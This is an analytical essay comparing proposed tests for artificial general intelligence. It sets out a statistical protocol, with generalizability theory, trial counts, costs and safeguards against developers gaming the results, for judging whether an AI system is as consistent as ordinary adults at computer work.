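In 2005 the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson suggested testing machines on people's jobs instead of on imitating their conversation. His employment test measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. The sample jobs in his lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this test as even more demanding than Ben Goertzel's, in which a robot enrols at a university and earns a degree. The range of jobs is a strength, but a different machine could do each one, so a collection of specialised machines might score well even if none of them were general. Nilsson hoped for a single system that could learn any of the jobs.

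A long-running question on the forecasting site Metaculus requires a single system to pass four tests. The system must hold a two-hour conversation without being identified as an AI by judges who are trying to detect it, assemble a model Ferrari from written instructions, score at least 75% on every subject in MMLU and 90% on average, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. But the conversation and the car each require only one successful demonstration, so a system that failed to assemble the car nine times out of ten could still qualify.

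Ng calls his proposal the Turing-AGI Test. A judge designs a work experience lasting several days and doesn't reveal it in advance. The test subject, a computer or a skilled professional, is given a computer with a browser and video calls to do the work. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. A computer passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Ng thinks developers tune their systems to GPQA and the AIME, at least indirectly, and keeping the task secret prevents this.

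Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, would test an AI system by searching for failures. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive things people can typically do. He would first give a system a large set of tasks for which typical human performance is known, and it would fail the test if it failed any of them. If it passed, a team with full access to its inner workings would have a month or two to find a cognitive task that people can typically do and it can't. Hassabis describes a similar procedure in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, with tens of thousands of tasks and a few hundred of the world's top experts looking for an obvious flaw.

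| Proposal | What varies | Who picks the tasks | What it takes to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test | The job | Nobody; it covers the jobs people already do | No fixed mark; the score is the share of jobs done acceptably |
| Metaculus question | Four kinds of task | The question's author, in public | One system does all four |
| Turing-AGI Test | The job, over several days | A judge, in secret | Work as good as a skilled person's |
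| Legg's and Hassabis's search | Thousands of tasks, then whatever the searchers try | Testers, then searchers | Nobody can find a failure |

None of these proposals measures how often a system succeeds when it repeats a task, and only Ng's specifies several days of work.

### A person would fail an unlimited search

An open search can find weaknesses that no fixed list of tasks covers. In October 2023, Legg conceded in Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* that no set of tests could include everything people can do. He would still call a system an AGI for all practical purposes if people made an effort to find a gap and couldn't.

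No person would pass either. Someone who fails only one easy task in 1,000 has about a one in 22,000 chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of getting through 10,000 such tasks without a failure, even before the searchers start looking for flaws. Fridman raised a version of this objection with Hassabis, saying that people have obvious limits too and that experts would soon take a system's strengths for granted and focus on some flaw. Hassabis agreed that he would also look for great achievements, such as a system discovering relativity when it knew only what people had written by 1900, but almost every human would fail that test too.

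The result of a search also depends on how hard people look. If 300 experts each tried 50 tasks a day for 40 working days, they would try 600,000 tasks. A system that failed one task in 10,000 would fail about 60 times, and a person who failed one in 100 would fail about 6,000 times. Both would fail a test that allows no failures, although the person fails a hundred times as often. Firstpost quotes a less strict standard from Hassabis, that an average person shouldn't find a trivial flaw so easily. That standard is more useful because testers can also measure how long it takes to find a flaw in a person.

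Testers also have to decide what "people can typically do" means. Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* reports that the average person scored 66% on the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, but that the combined answers of five to ten people include a correct one for every puzzle. If testers count a puzzle as easy because one member of a group solved it, they are comparing the machine with the group rather than with a typical person.

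A fair search would look for failures in both people and the system being tested. The searchers would spend equal time on each, use the same interface for both, and not know which they were testing. Other people would then try every task that exposed a failure, to confirm that most people could do it. The result would be the number of confirmed failures per hour of searching, for people and for the system.

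This wouldn't be perfectly fair. Searchers could often recognise the machine by its speed or its knowledge of Finnish. They would also know more ways to trip people up, because psychologists have spent more than a century collecting illusions and puzzles such as Wason's cards. Hernández-Orallo, in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, describes adversarial testing in which a machine replaces the human judge and gets better at judging as it goes. Such a judge could test the people and the system equally hard, though the people would tire much sooner.

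### Where the variation comes from

A system that passes Ng's test as a call-centre operator might have failed as a bookkeeper, a week later, or with a trainer who gave vaguer instructions. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, estimates how much such changes affect scores. Older test theory treats everything that makes a score unrepeatable as a single error, while generalizability theory divides that error by source (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*). Testers first run a generalizability study to estimate how much each source contributes, then use those estimates in a decision study to predict how precise other test designs would be.

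Song and colleagues applied this to 120 pieces of writing by 30 students of Chinese. Two people and seven AI models marked each piece. The people marked more reliably than the models overall, and combining human and AI marks improved reliability.

For a test of an AI system, the sources could be domains, days, settings and whatever is left over, such as differences between questions and chance lapses. In the simplest version, the variance of the average score is

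V(domain)/d + V(day)/t + V(setting)/s + V(leftover)/n

where d, t, s and n are the numbers of domains, days, settings and questions. The square root of the total is the standard error. Suppose the four variances are 100, 4, 64 and 400 (invented numbers, for scores out of 100), and compare two designs with 200 questions each.

| Source | Variance | One domain, one day, one setting | Ten domains, five days, four settings |
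|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Day | 4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Setting | 64 | 64 | 16 |
| Leftover | 400 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 170 | 28.8 |
| Standard error | | 13.0 points | 5.4 points |

Spreading the same 200 questions more widely cuts the error by more than half. Increasing the first design to 2,000 questions would barely reduce its error, to about 13 points. In the wider design, settings are the largest remaining source of error. Doubling them to eight would reduce the total error to 4.6 points, while doubling the days would reduce it only to 5.3.

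The usual standard error for an exam includes only the leftover variance. For the first design, it is 1.4 points. That is about right for a claim about similar questions in the same domain and conditions, but a claim about general ability needs a standard error nine times as large.

This simplified formula ignores interactions between factors, such as a system handling cluttered files well in law but not in chemistry. It also treats the ten domains as a sample from a larger set. If the claim is only about those ten, differences between them add no uncertainty to the average, and the error falls to 4.3 points.

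*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the theory to real tests of language models. In two applications, on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. On a safety benchmark where models marked the answers, most of the variance came from the choice of marking models, while on MMLU, which has an answer key, most came from the choice of questions. Because the main source of error differs between tests, testers need a small pilot to find it before spending the rest of the budget.

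### Reporting the variation

Testers who want one dependable score use this analysis to average out the variation, but a consistency test reports the variation as its result. In the invented example, the standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) show that the system's performance typically varies by 10 points between domains, 8 between settings and 2 between days. Reporting the variation changes how testers should spend their budget. Messing found that asking every MMLU question three times gave an average with 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the best allocation of the same budget. But a consistency test needs repeated questions to distinguish lapses from missing abilities.

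Four settings may be enough to estimate an average score reasonably well, but not to measure how much scores vary between settings. If scores in four settings have a standard deviation of 8 points, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 4.5 to 30, assuming a bell curve and no other error. Twenty settings would narrow that range to between 6 and 12.

Outsiders usually can't test consistency using published results. Hernández-Orallo told Science News that many developers report only one accuracy figure per benchmark and don't show which questions a model got right.

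### How many trials a reliability claim needs

Some jobs require a very low failure rate, and it takes many trials to show that a system meets that requirement. If a system fails each trial with probability p, its chance of passing n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials with no failures, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

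| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed if there are no failures | Trials needed if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | about 30 | about 46 |
| Under 1% | about 300 | about 470 |
| Under 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |

Even a system that meets the standard will often fail such a test. If its true failure rate were 0.05%, half the claimed maximum, it would have a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

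The trials also have to be independent. Humanity's First Exam collects 3,264 answers from each model, but they come from only 136 families of similar questions. If a model either always succeeds or always fails on a family, the exam has only 136 independent trials, and a perfect score would show only that the model fails fewer than about 2.2% of such families. Likewise, 3,000 attempts at one task measure a system's reliability only on that task.

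A limit of 0.1% could make sense for software that moves money between bank accounts. But most people would not meet it, so it would be far too strict a requirement for general intelligence.

### One possible protocol

The following test would check whether a system is about as consistent as ordinary adults at mental work on a computer. The numbers are choices that testers could change after a pilot.

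1. **Register the rules.** Before the test, the testers publish the claim, the domains, the exact version of the system, the analysis and the rule for passing. Reynolds recommends a public registry with timestamps. The domains should come from an existing list, such as the one that Hendrycks and colleagues took from human testing, so that nobody can choose them to suit a system.
2. **Write new tasks.** Each of ten domains has 20 families of tasks, with five versions of each task that take an adult about ten minutes. Some should be very easy, because human tests, as Davis warns in a chapter for the OECD, take the basic features of human intelligence for granted.
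3. **Vary the setting.** Instructions are clear or vague, files are tidy or cluttered, and tools work properly or sometimes break, which makes eight settings. When instructions are vague, the test-taker can ask someone what they mean. Because every setting combines the same three changes, the testers can compare all the clear tasks with all the vague ones, instead of estimating a spread from a few unrelated settings.
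4. **Test people.** Two hundred adults each receive 20 families, two from each domain. They work on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and 29, and each time they see a new version of each task in a different setting. One family teaches an invented job, such as handling refunds for an airline, and gives feedback and harder cases on later days.
5. **Give the system the same work.** The system takes all 200 people's sets of tasks on the same schedule. Each sitting starts with no memory of the others, but the system can keep its notes from day to day, as people can. Both have a browser and a spreadsheet. The people may not use AI, and the system may not get help from people. Its version, harness and spending limit stay the same throughout.
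6. **Mark the work blind.** Software marks answers that have a key. Two people mark everything else without knowing who or what produced it.
7. **Repeat the failures.** The system tries every failed task ten more times from a fresh start, along with a random sample of the tasks it passed.
8. **Search for more failures.** Experts spend two weeks looking for further weaknesses in both people and the system, under the rules for a fair search described above.

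A panel of AI models would mark the work more cheaply, but the models might share blind spots. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. Their ratings agreed more with one another than with those of human experts, and combining them made it harder to identify the classes that learned most. The choice of model and prompt explained only 15% of the error, so choosing a better model or prompt would not have helped much.

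### Setting the pass mark

Each sitting produces four results: the share of tasks done correctly, the share of families done correctly on all five days, the spread of scores across domains, and the drop from the easiest setting to the hardest. Reynolds proposes thresholds for his stability measures but calls them illustrative, because researchers don't yet have the data to set them. In this protocol, the human group's results provide that data.

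Few people would reach the median on all four measures, as would be true of Google DeepMind's ten faculties. The testers could instead set a mark for each measure so that 75% of people reach all four. If the measures were unrelated, about 93% of people would have to reach each mark, since 0.93⁴ is about 0.75. The system would pass if at least 75% of its sittings reached all four marks and the search found no more confirmed failures per hour in the system than in people.

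Each person attempts only ten tasks in each domain, so chance will strongly affect the domain scores. The system attempts the same number, so the comparison is still fair. But the results of one system's 200 sittings will probably vary less than those of 200 people, so its pass rate could easily be close to 0% or 100%. The testers should therefore also publish the system's average on each measure and where that average falls among the people's results.

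The figure of 75% is a judgement, and a stricter one could be defended, but it matters more that the figure is fixed before anyone sees the results. Marcus, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, quotes a post in which Legg defines AGI as better than typical human performance on "virtually all" cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Marcus calls this a subtle redefinition that moves the goalposts. Legg's 2023 definition was quite similar, so the accusation may be too harsh, but the wording matters because "virtually all" allows a few failures, while the test Legg described in 2025 allows none.

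### Cost

The estimates below are rough, and the hourly rates are assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks | 200 families, 20 hours each at $50 an hour | $200,000 |
| Human group | 20,000 attempts of ten minutes at $30 an hour | $100,000 |
| Running the system | 20,000 attempts at $1 each | $20,000 |
| Marking | 20,000 answers, two markers, three minutes each at $50 an hour | $100,000 |
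| Search | 20 experts for two weeks, plus people for them to test | $200,000 |
| Total | | $620,000 |

That is somewhat more than the $500,000 prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam. Running the system is the cheapest part, which may explain why most benchmarks test many models and few people. Testing a second system at the same time would add about $70,000 for running and marking, plus its share of the search. But developers may see the tasks once their systems have taken the test, so each new round would need new tasks.

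### How developers could game it

A developer could enter the test many times and publish only its best result. Messing cites evidence that companies have done this on a public leaderboard. If ten equally good versions of a system took separate tests, each with a standard error of 5.4 points, on average the best score would be about 8 points too high. Publishing every registered entry would prevent this.

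Developers could also train on the kinds of change the test includes, such as vague instructions or cluttered files. Reynolds would choose the particular changes by lottery and reveal the random seeds only afterwards, which prevents developers from preparing for specific items but not from training on these kinds of change in general. If that training works on new tasks, the system has become more consistent, and its users will benefit.

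The month-long schedule would also give a provider that runs its own model time to cheat, since it could see the tasks on day 1 and secretly fix the weaknesses by day 29. Testers could use ordinary customer accounts to make their requests harder to identify, and add some new families of tasks on the last day. They should be suspicious if the system had improved much more than people on the old families but no more than people on the new ones. An unusually good memory could produce the same pattern, so they would also have to inspect the system's notes.

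The human results could be wrong too. Bored or badly paid people make careless mistakes, which would make the system look better by comparison. People who secretly used a chatbot would make the comparison meaningless. The testers should supervise the group and pay a bonus for correct answers.

### What a result would mean

If a system passed, it would be about as consistent as these adults on this range of tasks over four weeks. That would refute the consistency argument's claim about current systems, at least for that system and the kinds of consistency tested. It would not show that the system could run a shop for a year or do physical work, or that its failure rate was very low. Even if the system made no mistakes, a test with 200 families could show only that it fails fewer than about 1.5% of such families (3/200).

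Passing the test would also not settle whether the system is an AGI. Some definitions require expert performance, or abilities outside the ten domains. Applying the result to untested domains would also mean assuming that the tested ones are representative.

Low scores in one domain would show a gap in the system's abilities. Failures that mostly disappeared on repetition would show unreliability. If its scores dropped much more than people's in the harder settings, that would show that its skill depends on tidy conditions. Whether any of these counted against general intelligence would again depend on how the term is defined. For example, if a system failed only because it had forgotten the airline's refund rules by day 29, its defenders could point out that Henry Molaison would have forgotten them too.
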